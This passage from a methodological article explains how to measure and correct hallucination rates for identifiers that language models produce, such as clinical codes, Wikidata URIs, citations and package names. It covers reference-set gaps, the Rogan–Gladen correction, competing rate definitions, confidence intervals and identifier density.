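| GPT-5.2 | 72.3% → 15.6% | 45.0% → 23.3% | 5.4% → 11.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.5% → 20.4% | 55.3% → 25.5% | 9.0% → 14.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.2% → 19.6% | 31.8% → 25.2% | 4.8% → 14.1% |

For every model, precision and recall fell while character overlap rose. The figures without RAG are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. GPT-5.2's recall of 45% would mean that it found and correctly coded 45% of the annotated phrases, but it coded only 30% correctly when it was given all of them. Finding and coding a phrase should be harder than coding one that is supplied. The precision and recall scores for the mentions condition may therefore count a phrase as correct if the model found it but gave it the wrong code. Born and colleagues do not define the two scores clearly enough to settle this.

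If RAG did reduce accuracy, the search may have been responsible. It used only the phrase, without the rest of the note, and a short abbreviation such as "MCV" may not resemble the full name of the right concept. The model can't choose the right code if it is not among the five candidates. Born and colleagues do not report how often this happened, so we can't separate search failures from model failures in their results.

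The instructions for both the RAG and end-to-end conditions allowed a model to write 000000000 if no candidate was suitable. This string is a way of declining to answer, but it would fail the format check because it starts with zero. The very low rates with RAG suggest that Born and colleagues excluded it, though they don't say so. If they didn't, the single nonexistent code from each Claude model might be this string rather than an invented code. A study that permits such an answer should report its frequency separately.

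### Newer models

All three models are now well behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6* ranks that model 37th of the 240 models it tracks, down from second of 155 at its release in February 2026. Born and colleagues ran the models without tools for looking up codes and without extended reasoning, which had lowered accuracy in their early trials. Newer models may do better on both counts, but the study can't show by how much.

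SNOMED International now runs a public test, the *SNOMED CT Entity Linking AI Benchmark*, that could provide an answer. It uses newly annotated discharge summaries from the same hospital database and accepts new systems continuously. Researchers who used it would not depend on Emtelligent's annotations, and they could run the five checks on the same outputs.

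## Correcting for an incomplete reference set

Wikidata and SNOMED CT each have an official list of identifiers, so a program can check whether an identifier exists. Scientific publications have no such list, and each index, such as PubMed for medicine or OpenAlex for research in general, omits some papers. A real paper can therefore be missing from the reference set and be counted as hallucinated. Researchers then have to estimate how many of the papers counted as hallucinated are real and correct the rate.

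A citation (here, one entry in a paper's bibliography) identifies a work mainly by its title, authors, venue and year. A check usually searches an index for the title, but real works can fail for several reasons besides parsing errors. The machine-learning conference ICLR (2026) screened its submissions for hallucinated citations, and its program flagged real papers whose non-English titles the authors had translated. A work may also be too new for the index, so *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) added a web search as a second step.

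Such failures can greatly outnumber provable hallucinations. In an audit of computing-education papers, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) started with 464 suspicious citations and manually confirmed 30 as hallucinated. It counted only citations with verifiably false details, so the other 434 may include some hallucinations.

### From the observed rate to the true rate

Two numbers describe the errors of a check. Sensitivity is the share of hallucinated citations that it flags, and specificity is the share of real citations that it passes. The false-alarm rate is 1 minus the specificity. The flags consist of hallucinated citations that the check caught and real ones that it flagged by mistake:

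```
observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)
```

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

```
true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)
```

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula this way and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978.

Suppose a check flags 1.5% of citations, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99. The true rate is then 0.005 / 0.89, or about 0.56%. For 100,000 citations, the numbers are:

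| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 506 | 56 | 562 |
| Real | 994 | 98,444 | 99,438 |
| Total | 1,500 | 98,500 | 100,000 |

The check correctly passes 99% of real citations, but two in three of the citations it flags as hallucinated are real. This is because real citations are so much more common that the 1% it wrongly flags outnumber all the hallucinated ones.

For the same reason, the result depends far more on specificity than on sensitivity:

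| Sensitivity | Specificity | True rate if the observed rate is 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.985 | 0% |
| 0.90 | 0.990 | 0.56% |
| 0.90 | 0.995 | 1.12% |
| 0.80 | 0.990 | 0.63% |
| 1.00 | 0.990 | 0.51% |

Half a percentage point of specificity can double the estimate or reduce it to zero, while ten points of sensitivity barely change it.

A small test sample can't measure specificity precisely enough for rare errors. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a program that judged whether two comments on a paper made the same point. The program wrongly matched 3 of 94 pairs known to differ, a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. With that false-alarm rate, the correction turns any observed rate below 3.2% into a negative estimate, which the study sets to zero. A citation check with the same specificity couldn't measure a rate of 1.5%.

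The correction also assumes that the program's error rates are the same for everything it checks, but they can vary greatly with the age of the cited work. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested language models as citation checkers in *HALLMARK*. GPT-5.1, working from memory, wrongly flagged 41% of real citations to papers from 2021 to 2023 and 76% of those to papers from 2024 and 2025. Applying the first rate to the newer papers would count the extra false alarms as hallucinations.

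### An audit of 111 million citations

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) audits 111 million citations in 2.5 million papers. The papers come from three preprint archives (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from a random 10% sample of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues excluded the 18.2% of citations that had no title and checked the rest in three steps:

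1. A program searched for each title in the combined records of OpenAlex and another large index, Semantic Scholar. It accepted small differences, such as up to three changed characters. It also accepted a title that began or ended with the whole of another title, if the shorter one had at least 10 letters or digits.
2. GPT-4o-mini removed citations to non-academic sources, such as news articles, and extracted titles again where the first extraction might have gone wrong. The program then repeated the search, which left 1.54% of citations unmatched.
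3. The program searched for the remaining citations on Google Scholar. It accepted a citation if Google Scholar listed the paper itself, or if at least three other records cited it or mentioned its exact title.

The third step requires several mentions because Google Scholar also lists works found only in other papers' bibliographies. A single paper with a hallucinated citation can therefore create a record that seems to confirm the citation. Zhao and colleagues found that records based only on bibliographies have become more common since 2024, so a reference set can include invented works as well as omit real ones.

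Even after these steps, some unmatched citations were real. To estimate how many, Zhao and colleagues used the share of unmatched citations before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as a baseline. That share was fairly stable, and they assume that language models had invented none of those citations. The baseline therefore covers ordinary citation errors, gaps in the indexes and citations that people made up.

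They estimated the increase over this baseline with a regression:

```
U = α + ε_t + γ_j + error
```

U is 1 if a citation is unmatched and 0 otherwise. The term ε_t is the change between November 2022 and month t, and serves as the hallucination rate for that month. The term γ_j adjusts for the cited venue j, so a shift towards poorly indexed journals doesn't look like a rise in hallucinations.

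Multiplying ε_t by the month's total citations gives the number of hallucinated ones. Zhao and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to these monthly numbers and used it to project the last months of 2025, for which they had no data. Their total for the year across the four archives was 146,932 hallucinated citations. Because the curve rises, the projected months have the highest counts, so the total is not reliable to all six digits.

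### How well the baseline works

Subtracting the baseline serves the same purpose as the numerator of the correction formula, which subtracts the false-alarm rate from the observed rate. Zhao and colleagues don't then divide by sensitivity + specificity − 1, so their count is too low if the check misses hallucinations. If the check caught 80% of them, the corrected total would be about 184,000.

The check probably misses some hallucinated citations. It compares only titles, so a real title with invented authors passes. An invented title such as "Attention Is All You Need for Protein Folding" could also pass, because it begins with the title of a real paper. For PubMed Central, Zhao and colleagues also dropped citations to venues that appeared fewer than 10 times before 2023. This removed false alarms from obscure journals, but it would also remove a hallucinated citation to a journal that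 doesn't exist.

The baseline could also make the count too high. The indexes have had years to add the works cited in 2022, but they may not yet have added some of the recent works cited in 2025 papers. The false-alarm rate would then have risen since the baseline, and the regression estimate would include that rise as hallucination.

A manual check gives some support to the baseline method, which predicts what share of unmatched citations are hallucinated. If the unmatched share had risen from 0.2% to 0.5%, for example, the prediction would be 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%. Eight students searched the web, without using language models, for 100 unmatched citations from each of the four archives, all from the third quarter of 2025. In every archive, the prediction fell within the 95% confidence interval of the students' result. With only 100 citations per archive, such an interval can be almost 20 percentage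 points wide, so the predictions could still be moderately wrong. The students examined only unmatched citations, so their work doesn't show how many hallucinated citations were counted as matched.

### The audit in The Lancet

Topaz and colleagues published a second audit as a letter in The Lancet in May 2026. They examined 2.5 million papers that appeared in PubMed Central between January 2023 and February 2026 and tried to identify each hallucinated citation rather than estimate a total from a baseline.

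CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes a program that took the PubMed identifier attached to each citation, retrieved the record with that identifier and compared it with the citation's details. Several filters removed false alarms from the mismatches, and the program then searched for the rest in PubMed, Crossref (a registry of publications), OpenAlex and Google Scholar. A citation counted as fabricated if it was absent from all four, and as an ordinary error if the work existed but the identifier was wrong.

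The audit counted 4,046 of 97.1 million citations as fabricated, in 2,810 papers. In an interview with 林 (2026), *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, Topaz called false alarms the hardest technical problem, because even a tiny error rate produces a huge number of them at this scale. A false-alarm rate of 0.01% would have produced about 9,700 false flags, more than twice the number of citations the audit counted as fabricated.

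The reported precision was 91%, meaning 91% of the flags were right. The figure appears as accuracy in the interview, but 91% accuracy would mean nearly nine million wrong verdicts. In *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), Cochrane's head of research integrity told Retraction Watch that the validation used 500 records and that the letter left out considerable detail about its methods.

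A precision of 91% implies about 364 false flags, or 1.5 per 10,000 papers. The audit reports about 4 fabricated citations per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 56.9 in early 2026. If the false flags were spread evenly across papers, they made up more than a third of the flags in 2023 but under 3% in early 2026. Subtracting them would raise the growth from 14-fold to about 22-fold. A single precision figure for the whole period can therefore hide large differences between years.

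### Two very different rates for the same archive

The Lancet audit reports 51.3 fabricated citations per 10,000 papers in PubMed Central for late 2025. With an average of 39 checked citations per paper, that is about 0.013% of citations. Zhao and colleagues' rates for most PubMed Central journals are between 0.11% and 0.24%, or 8 to 18 times as high.

Much of the gap probably comes from the 23% of citations that Topaz and colleagues excluded because they had no PubMed identifier, a limitation noted in Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026). Hallucinated citations should be especially common in that group, because a paper that doesn't exist has no identifier. A hallucinated citation could enter the audit only if it carried another paper's identifier. Practical Neurology also notes that the validation didn't measure recall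 (sensitivity), so nobody knows how many hallucinations the filters removed.

Publishers can investigate the 4,046 citations individually, and most of them were correctly flagged as hallucinated. Zhao and colleagues' estimate is a better guide to the total, but it can't show which unmatched citations are hallucinated.

### Automatic checkers and rare hallucinations

The same arithmetic applies to tools that screen single papers. Kim and colleagues tested 13 such tools and found false-alarm rates from 4.3% to 70.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an old model, caught 48% of hallucinated citations and flagged 5% of real ones. If 2% of citations were hallucinated, only about 16% of its flags would be correct. It would flag 5.9% of all citations, so the observed rate would be almost three times the true rate.

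Letting GPT-5.1 search indexes up to five times per citation raised the share of hallucinations it caught from 84% to 97%, but also raised its false-alarm rate from 41% to 48%. The model tended to flag a citation as soon as one index had no match. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a citation only if several indexes lack it or its details contradict a record, and having a person review other doubtful cases.

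Combining indexes helps most when their gaps don't overlap. If two indexes each lacked 5% of real works and the gaps were independent, only 0.25% of works would be missing from both. But a small non-English journal may be missing from both for the same reason, so researchers have to measure the combined false-alarm rate.

Kim and colleagues' best system first applies fixed rules, then sends uncertain cases to Claude Sonnet 4.6. It caught 99% of hallucinations with a false-alarm rate of 3.7%. They treat this performance as an upper bound because they developed the rules alongside the benchmark. Even at those rates, if 2% of citations were hallucinated, only about a third of the flagged citations would be hallucinated.

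### Choosing a sample to check by hand

When hallucinations are rare, checking a sample of flags by hand is the most efficient way to correct the rate. It gives the precision, and the true rate follows from:

```
true rate = observed rate × precision / sensitivity
```

In the worked example, precision is 506 / 1,500, or 33.7%, and the formula again gives 0.56%. If a person checked 300 flags and found 100 hallucinations, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 0.47% to 0.65%, assuming the sensitivity is known to be 0.90. Measuring specificity directly takes more work and gives a less precise estimate. If the check flagged 10 of 1,000 citations known to be real, the true rate could be anything from zero to about 1.1%.

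A sample of passes must be large to show whether the check misses many hallucinations. In the example, about one pass in 1,760 is hallucinated, so a sample of 1,000 would more likely than not contain none. That result would still be compatible with up to 0.3% of passes being hallucinated, more than half the estimated true rate.

Testing the check on known hallucinations is an easier way to estimate sensitivity. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports that its tool flagged 94 of 100 hallucinated citations from papers at NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference. Someone had already found those 100, so the tool may do worse on ones that are harder to spot. The test included no real citations, so the tool's false-alarm rate is unknown.

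Precision measured in one study can't be reused where hallucinations are more or less common. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked citations that language models had written on request, which are invented far more often than citations in published papers. When GPT-4.1-mini rechecked 75 flagged citations with a web search, it found only 8 were real, so about 89% of the flags were correct. Using that 89% in the worked example would give a true rate of about 1.5% instead of 0.56%.

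## From checked identifiers to a rate

Once a program has checked and sorted the identifiers, the researcher knows how many each output contains and how many of those are hallucinated. To turn these counts into a percentage, the researcher must decide how to count an output in which only some of the identifiers are hallucinated, and what to do with an output that contains none. The same outputs can give a rate of 20% or 50%, depending on those decisions.

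### Five rates for the same outputs

Suppose a study has N outputs. Output i contains n_i identifiers, of which x_i are hallucinated. Its hallucinated share, s_i, is x_i / n_i, or 0 if the output contains no identifiers. Researchers can then calculate:

```
identifier-level rate    = (x_1 + ... + x_N) / (n_1 + ... + n_N)

output-level rate        = (outputs with x_i ≥ 1) / N

all-hallucinated rate    = (outputs with n_i ≥ 1 and x_i = n_i) / N

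mean share               = (s_1 + ... + s_N) / N

distinct-identifier rate = (different hallucinated identifiers)
                           / (different identifiers)
```

In the following example, the letters A to D stand for identifiers that exist, and X and Y for invented ones:

| Output | Identifiers | Hallucinated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, X | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| 2 | A, B, D | 0 of 3 | 0% |
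| 3 | X, Y | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| 4 | A | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| 5 | none | none | 0% by convention |

These five outputs give the following rates:

| Rate | All five outputs | Without the empty output |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier-level | 3/10 = 30% | 30% |
| Output-level | 2/5 = 40% | 2/4 = 50% |
| All-hallucinated | 1/5 = 20% | 1/4 = 25% |
| Mean share | 1.25/5 = 25% | 1.25/4 = 31.25% |
| Distinct-identifier | 2/6 = 33% | 33% |

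A quarter of the identifiers in output 1 are hallucinated, so it adds 1 to the count behind the output-level rate, 0.25 to the sum behind the mean share and 0 to the all-hallucinated count. The same ordering holds for every partly hallucinated output, so the mean share always lies between the other two rates.

The identifier-level rate is also an average of the shares, but an output with four identifiers has four times the weight of an output with one. Among outputs that contain identifiers, the rate exceeds the mean share if outputs with more identifiers tend to have larger hallucinated shares. Here it is slightly lower (30% against 31.25%) because the output with the largest hallucinated share has only two identifiers.

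*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) defines a similar pair of rates for captions: the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image, and the share of sentences that mention at least one such object.

### Repeated identifiers

The distinct-identifier rate counts X and A once each, although X occurs in two outputs and A in three. It can differ greatly from the identifier-level rate. Among the clinical codes that Born and colleagues studied, 11% to 19% of all codes did not exist, compared with 19% to 55% of distinct codes.

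The distinct-identifier rate also depends on how much output the researcher collects. Suppose a model invents 10% of its identifiers, never invents the same one twice, and picks the rest at random from 1,000 real ones. After 1,000 identifiers, it has used about 594 different real ones and 100 invented ones, so the rate is 14%. After 10,000, it has used practically all 1,000 real ones and 1,000 invented ones, so the rate is 50%, even though the model's behavior hasn't changed. Distinct-identifier rates from studies of different sizes are therefore hard to compare.

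Real models repeat the names they invent. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) studied crates, the packages of the programming language Rust. Six models wrote 16,764 pieces of code containing 48,494 references to crates. Of these references, 10,779 were not in the reference set, an identifier-level rate of 22.23%. The most frequent name that failed the check was `thread`, which occurred 1,086 times across the models. It is a module of Rust's standard library that the models had used as if it were a crate.

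Repetition also magnifies extraction errors. Five of the ten most frequent names in Zheng and colleagues' list are `trefcell`, `tu32`, `ttcplistener`, `thashset` and `tpoll`. They look like the ordinary Rust names `RefCell`, `u32`, `TcpListener`, `HashSet` and `Poll` with a stray "t" in front. Programmers often indent code with tabs, which many data formats write as `\t`, so the extraction program may have dropped the backslash and kept the "t". The five names occurred 1,348 times in total. If they are extraction errors, they raise the identifier-level rate noticeably but add only five names to the distinct count.

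### Two meanings of "macro-averaged"

Papers often call the identifier-level rate "micro-averaged" and give a "macro-averaged" rate next to it. A macro-averaged rate is the average of the rates calculated for each group, so every group has equal weight. The term doesn't indicate what the groups are.

Born and colleagues treat each distinct code as a group. A code either exists or doesn't, so each group's rate is 0% or 100%, and the average is the distinct-identifier rate. Djire and colleagues, who tested ways to reduce invented package names, treat each prompt as a group, and the average is the mean share, with empty outputs counted as 0. In the example above, the macro-averaged rate is 33% by one definition and 25% by the other.

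Djire and colleagues found large gaps between the identifier-level rate and the mean share. For a small Qwen model writing Rust, the two figures were 63.1% and 39.8%. For a small DeepSeek model writing Ruby, they were 40.8% and 17.6%. They conclude that prompts that draw long lists of packages are also more likely to produce hallucinations.

Empty outputs could produce the same gap. In the worked example, the mean share falls below the identifier-level rate only if the empty output is included. If 57% of the DeepSeek model's Ruby outputs had been empty, that alone would explain its gap, which is plausible for a model that named at most one package per prompt on average. The same explanation would require 37% of the Qwen model's outputs to be empty, which is less likely because its lists were long. Calculating the mean share again without the empty outputs would distinguish the two explanations.

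### Converting between identifiers and outputs

Suppose each identifier has the same probability p of being hallucinated, whatever happens to the others. An output with k identifiers is free of hallucinations only if all k exist, which has probability (1 − p)^k. This gives:

```
output-level rate = 1 − (1 − p)^k

p = 1 − (1 − output-level rate)^(1/k)
```

GPT-4o's output-level rate was 81% when it wrote Wikidata queries without looking anything up. If each query had four URIs, as the Eisenstein query does, the hallucination rate per URI, p, would be 1 − 0.19^(1/4), or about 34%, well below the output-level rate.

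The number of identifiers has a strong effect:

| p | 1 identifier | 4 identifiers | 10 identifiers | 350 identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3.9% | 9.6% | 97% |
| 5% | 5% | 18.5% | 40.1% | over 99.9% |
| 34% | 34% | 81.0% | 98.4% | over 99.9% |

The last column is close to 354, the average number of coded phrases in a hospital discharge summary in Born and colleagues' test data. A model that invented only one code in a hundred would still put at least one invented code into nearly every summary. An output-level rate is almost useless for such long outputs, because good and bad models would all score close to 100%.

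Unless hallucinations are assumed to be independent, an output-level rate gives only a range for the identifier-level rate. If every faulty query from GPT-4o contained one hallucinated URI out of four, the identifier-level rate would be 20%, and if all four were hallucinated, it would be 81%. A study that has already extracted the identifiers can count the hallucinated ones directly instead of converting from the output-level rate.

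### Why independence fails

Some questions are harder than others, so hallucinations cluster in certain outputs. Suppose each identifier has a 10% chance of being hallucinated on half the questions and a 58% chance on the other half, for an average of 34%. With four identifiers per output, 66% of outputs would contain at least one hallucination, compared with 81% if every identifier had a 34% chance. The rate is lower because more of the hallucinations fall in outputs that already contain one.

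Differences within an output have the opposite effect. Suppose every query has two relations with a 10% chance each and two entities with a 58% chance each. The average is again 34%, but the output-level rate is 86%. Real queries probably have such internal differences. When GPT-4o wrote queries directly, Sharma and colleagues found that it had exactly the right relations in 50% of them and exactly the right entities in 7%. Wikidata has far fewer relations than entities, and the same relations recur in many queries, so a model can memorize them more easily.

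The risk can also change as the output gets longer. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) found that when three models described images, invented objects tended to come late in the description. A model writing a long list of codes or packages might show the same pattern, perhaps because the ones it reproduces most reliably come first.

Even with a constant risk, longer outputs look worse by an output-level rate. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a test of models that interpret chest X-rays, 34.6% of the outputs between 173 and 413 characters long contained a hallucination, compared with 97.3% of those with at least 1,881 characters. A constant risk per character, chosen to fit the middle of the shorter group, would already give about 93% at 1,881 characters. Length alone could therefore explain most of the rise. (The very shortest outputs had a rate of 59.1%, but many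 came from one weak model.)

Asking a model for complete answers can raise its output-level rate without making the model less accurate, and asking for brief answers can lower the rate. Researchers comparing models or prompts can avoid this problem by comparing outputs with the same number of identifiers.

### Which rate suits which use

The right rate depends on how much damage one hallucinated identifier does. In a SPARQL query, that depends on where the identifier stands:

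| Position of the nonexistent URI | Effect on the result |
|---|---|
| A required triple | nothing matches, so the result is empty |
| A required triple in a query that counts matches | the answer is 0 |
| An optional triple | the matches remain, without the optional detail |
| One of two alternatives joined by `UNION` | only the other alternative's matches remain |
| A condition that excludes matches | nothing is excluded, so there may be too many matches |

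The output-level rate is the natural choice for benchmark queries, because most of their triples are required. Gashkov and colleagues treated every empty result as an error, which they could do because every question in their benchmarks has an answer. A count of 0 is more dangerous for a user than an empty result, because it looks like a real answer.

If one code in a list of 350 clinical codes is invented, the reader can still use the rest. The identifier-level rate estimates how many of the entries someone will have to correct. The mean share per output better describes what a typical user receives, because one very long output can't dominate it.

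Whether one invented package name affects the others depends on how the user installs them. If a user installs three packages with a single `pip install` command and one doesn't exist, the command fails and installs none of them. If the user installs them one at a time, the other two still work. The number of distinct invented names also matters, because an attacker could register any of them. In Churilov's study of package hallucinations, Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 605 distinct invented names across 1,098 mentions.

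The all-hallucinated rate is rarely useful as the main figure, since a model could put an invented identifier in every output and still score 0%. But it measures how often a user gets an output not worth repairing. If it is close to the output-level rate, outputs with any invented identifiers tend to have only invented ones, and a warning about the whole output makes sense. If it is much lower, marking individual identifiers is more helpful.

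### Refusals and empty outputs

An empty output leaves the identifier-level rate unchanged and lowers every rate that divides by the number of outputs. A model that refuses every prompt has an output-level rate of 0% and an undefined identifier-level rate (0/0).

Churilov's figures for five models from 2025 and 2026 show how much this can matter. After a check of the names against the live package registries, the rates were as follows. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures:

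| Model | Share of mentions hallucinated | Share of responses with a hallucination | Prompts refused | Share of answered prompts with a hallucination | Packages named per answered prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% | 2.37% | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% | 3.39% | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% | 3.69% | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% | 2.71% | 0.67 |
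| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% | 3.14% | 0.71 |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention and the lowest per response, which Churilov attributes mainly to its refusals. But even among answered prompts, its per-response rate is lower than those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, because it named fewer packages per answer and so had fewer chances to include an invented one.

The effect goes in the other direction for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It has the second-lowest rate per mention but the second-highest rate per answered prompt, and it named the most packages per answer.

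Leaving out the refusals can still bias the comparison, because a model may refuse the prompts on which it would have done worst. If GPT-5.4-mini had answered the prompts it refused and invented a package in 4.9% of those answers, its rate over all prompts would have equaled Gemini's 3.69%. Churilov also ran GPT-5.4-mini at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, which may have affected its refusals and its errors. Comparing the models only on prompts that all five answered would remove most of the bias, although those prompts might be easier than average.

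The same counting problem affects comparisons between programming languages. The models' hallucination rates for Python were about two to three times those for JavaScript when measured per mention, but five to nine times when measured per response. Half of the prompts were about Python, but they produced roughly 70% of the package mentions, so a Python response had more chances to include a hallucinated package.

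Djire and colleagues deal with empty outputs by adding a second score, which measures how many of the named packages are relevant to the task and how many of the relevant packages the model named. An empty output scores 0, and a method that lowers the hallucination rate by making the model say less will also score badly. The simplest safeguard is to report the share of empty outputs and the hallucination rate among non-empty outputs alongside every overall hallucination rate.

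### Confidence intervals

A rate from a sample of outputs is an estimate, and a confidence interval shows how far off it could be by chance. The textbook interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n the number of observations. It fails for rare events. If a study finds no hallucinations, p is 0 and the interval has zero width, as if the true rate were certainly 0. In simulations, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*) found that a nominal 95% interval of this type contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 questions.

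For a simple share, they recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which Churilov also uses:

```
(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

z = 1.96 for 95% confidence
```

In the experiment by Sharma and colleagues, GPT-4o with RAG wrote at least one URI outside the memory in 45 of the 394 QALD-10 test queries (11.4%), with a Wilson interval of 8.6% to 14.9%. GPT-5.4-mini's rate of 2.15% is based on 39,969 responses, so its interval is narrower, at 2.0% to 2.3%. These intervals cover chance variation in the sample but not errors in the reference set or the extraction, which can be much larger.

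The Wilson interval assumes independent observations. That is reasonable for an output-level rate with one output per question. For an identifier-level rate, it is usually wrong, because identifiers in the same output tend to succeed or fail together. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes a correction for such clusters, which here are the outputs. It adds a term for how strongly the results within each cluster move together:

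```
SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) × C )

C = the sum, over every ordered pair of different identifiers
    in the same output, of (y − p) × (y' − p)
```

SE is the ordinary standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), and y and y' are 1 for a hallucinated identifier and 0 for an existing one. In the worked example, the correction raises SE from 14.5 percentage points to 17.0. Five outputs are far too few for a meaningful interval, but in a study of 500 outputs with the same pattern, the correction would raise the margin of error around 30% from 2.8 points to 3.3.

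The difference grows with the length of the outputs. The test data in Born and colleagues' study contain 24,087 phrases but only 68 discharge summaries. If the codes were independent, GPT-5.2's rate of 14.28% would have a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points. If the correlation between two codes in the same summary were just 0.05, the 24,087 codes would carry about as much information as 1,300 independent ones, and the margin would be 1.9 points. Claude Opus 4.6's rate of 13.57% would then be well within that margin.

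A bootstrap gives a similar correction without a formula and works for any of the five rates except the distinct-identifier rate, which changes with the number of different outputs in the sample. The program:

1. draws as many outputs as the study has, at random and with replacement, so that some occur several times and others not at all;
2. calculates the rate from all the identifiers in the outputs it drew;
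3. repeats this thousands of times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The bootstrap must resample whole outputs rather than single identifiers to account for the correlation between identifiers in the same output. If the model answered each question several times, the bootstrap should resample whole questions. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides this cluster bootstrap as a Python library function.

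Bootstrap intervals and intervals from the clustered formula are both unreliable with few clusters. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, both were too narrow for small samples. Only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own success rate was accurate at every sample size they tried.

The five models Churilov tested answered the same prompts, but the statistical tests treat their results as independent samples. In these tests, GPT-5.4-mini's rate per mention is not significantly higher than Gemini's or DeepSeek's. It differs most from Claude Haiku 4.5's, by 1.38 points, but the rates per response for those two models don't differ significantly. A paired test, which compares two models prompt by prompt, could detect smaller differences because it accounts for how difficult each prompt is.

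Repeating an experiment on the same prompts doesn't replace a confidence interval, because a different set of prompts could produce a different rate. Djire and colleagues ran each method three times and reported how much the rate varied between runs. For greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable token, the variation was zero because every run gave the same output.

### When a study finds no hallucinations

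PGMR, the method that looks up each URI after the model has written the query, produced no URI outside the memory in the 394 test queries of QALD-10. The true rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of seeing no case in n outputs is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that leaves at least a 5% chance is:

```
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n
```

This is the rule of three. For 394 outputs, it gives 0.76%, or about one in 130. The upper end of the Wilson interval is slightly higher, 0.97%, because the rule of three puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, an article on medical trials, describes a formula that also works for other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the limit would be about 1.2%.

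*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* applies the rule to side effects of drugs and also considers how thoroughly a study looked for them. Thoroughness matters for identifiers too. If a check caught only 80% of hallucinated outputs, finding none in 394 would be compatible with a true rate of up to 0.95%. PGMR takes its URIs from the same list that serves as the reference set, so the limit measures little beyond how often a URI might bypass the lookup.

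The choice of n also matters. With RAG, GPT-5.2 wrote no nonexistent SNOMED CT codes. Each Claude model wrote one, or 0.003% of its codes, which implies a total of roughly 33,000. If GPT-5.2 wrote about as many in total, the rule of three would put its rate below 0.01% of codes. But the codes came from 68 discharge summaries, and with n = 68 the upper limit is about 4% of summaries. The model could still invent codes for a kind of note not represented among the 68.

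## Wrong identifiers that happen to exist

An invented identifier passes an existence check if the knowledge base has assigned it to something else. How often this happens depends on density, the share of well-formed identifiers in a given range that are assigned. A model can therefore guess equally often in two knowledge bases but have very different hallucination rates.

### From guesses to an observed rate

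Suppose each output contains one identifier, a share f of the outputs are random guesses, and every other identifier exists. If each guess is equally likely to be any number in a range with density d, a guess exists with probability d and is absent with probability 1 − d. This gives:

```
observed hallucination rate = f × (1 − d)

f = observed hallucination rate / (1 − d)
```

If half the outputs are guesses and 80% of the range is assigned, the observed rate is 10%. The remaining guesses, which make up 40% of outputs, are identifiers that exist but are wrong, except for the rare guess that is right by luck.

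The formula assumes that guesses are spread evenly over the range, but real guesses are uneven because a model tends to write numbers that resemble those in its training data. If the guesses fall in several ranges with different densities, the researcher has to apply the formula to each range and add the results.

### Density in the Human Phenotype Ontology

The Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) is a standard vocabulary for the signs and symptoms of disease, used mainly for rare disorders. Each term's identifier has seven digits that don't encode its meaning, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. The HPO had 18,988 terms in 2025, according to *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers* (Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2025). These terms use only 0.19% of the ten million possible seven-digit numbers, so a number chosen uniformly at random would almost never be a real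 identifier.

However, 34% of the HPO's identifiers begin with 000. These terms, about 6,460 in total, take up about 65% of a block of 10,000 numbers. Outside the block, 0.13% of numbers are assigned. The table shows what an existence check would report if 90% of a model's outputs were guesses. This is my own calculation from the published figures, not a result from the paper.

| Where the guesses fall | Observed hallucination rate |
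|---|---|
| Evenly over all seven-digit numbers | 90% |
| Half in the 000 block, half outside it | 61% |
| Only in the 000 block | 32% |

The model is equally bad in all three rows.

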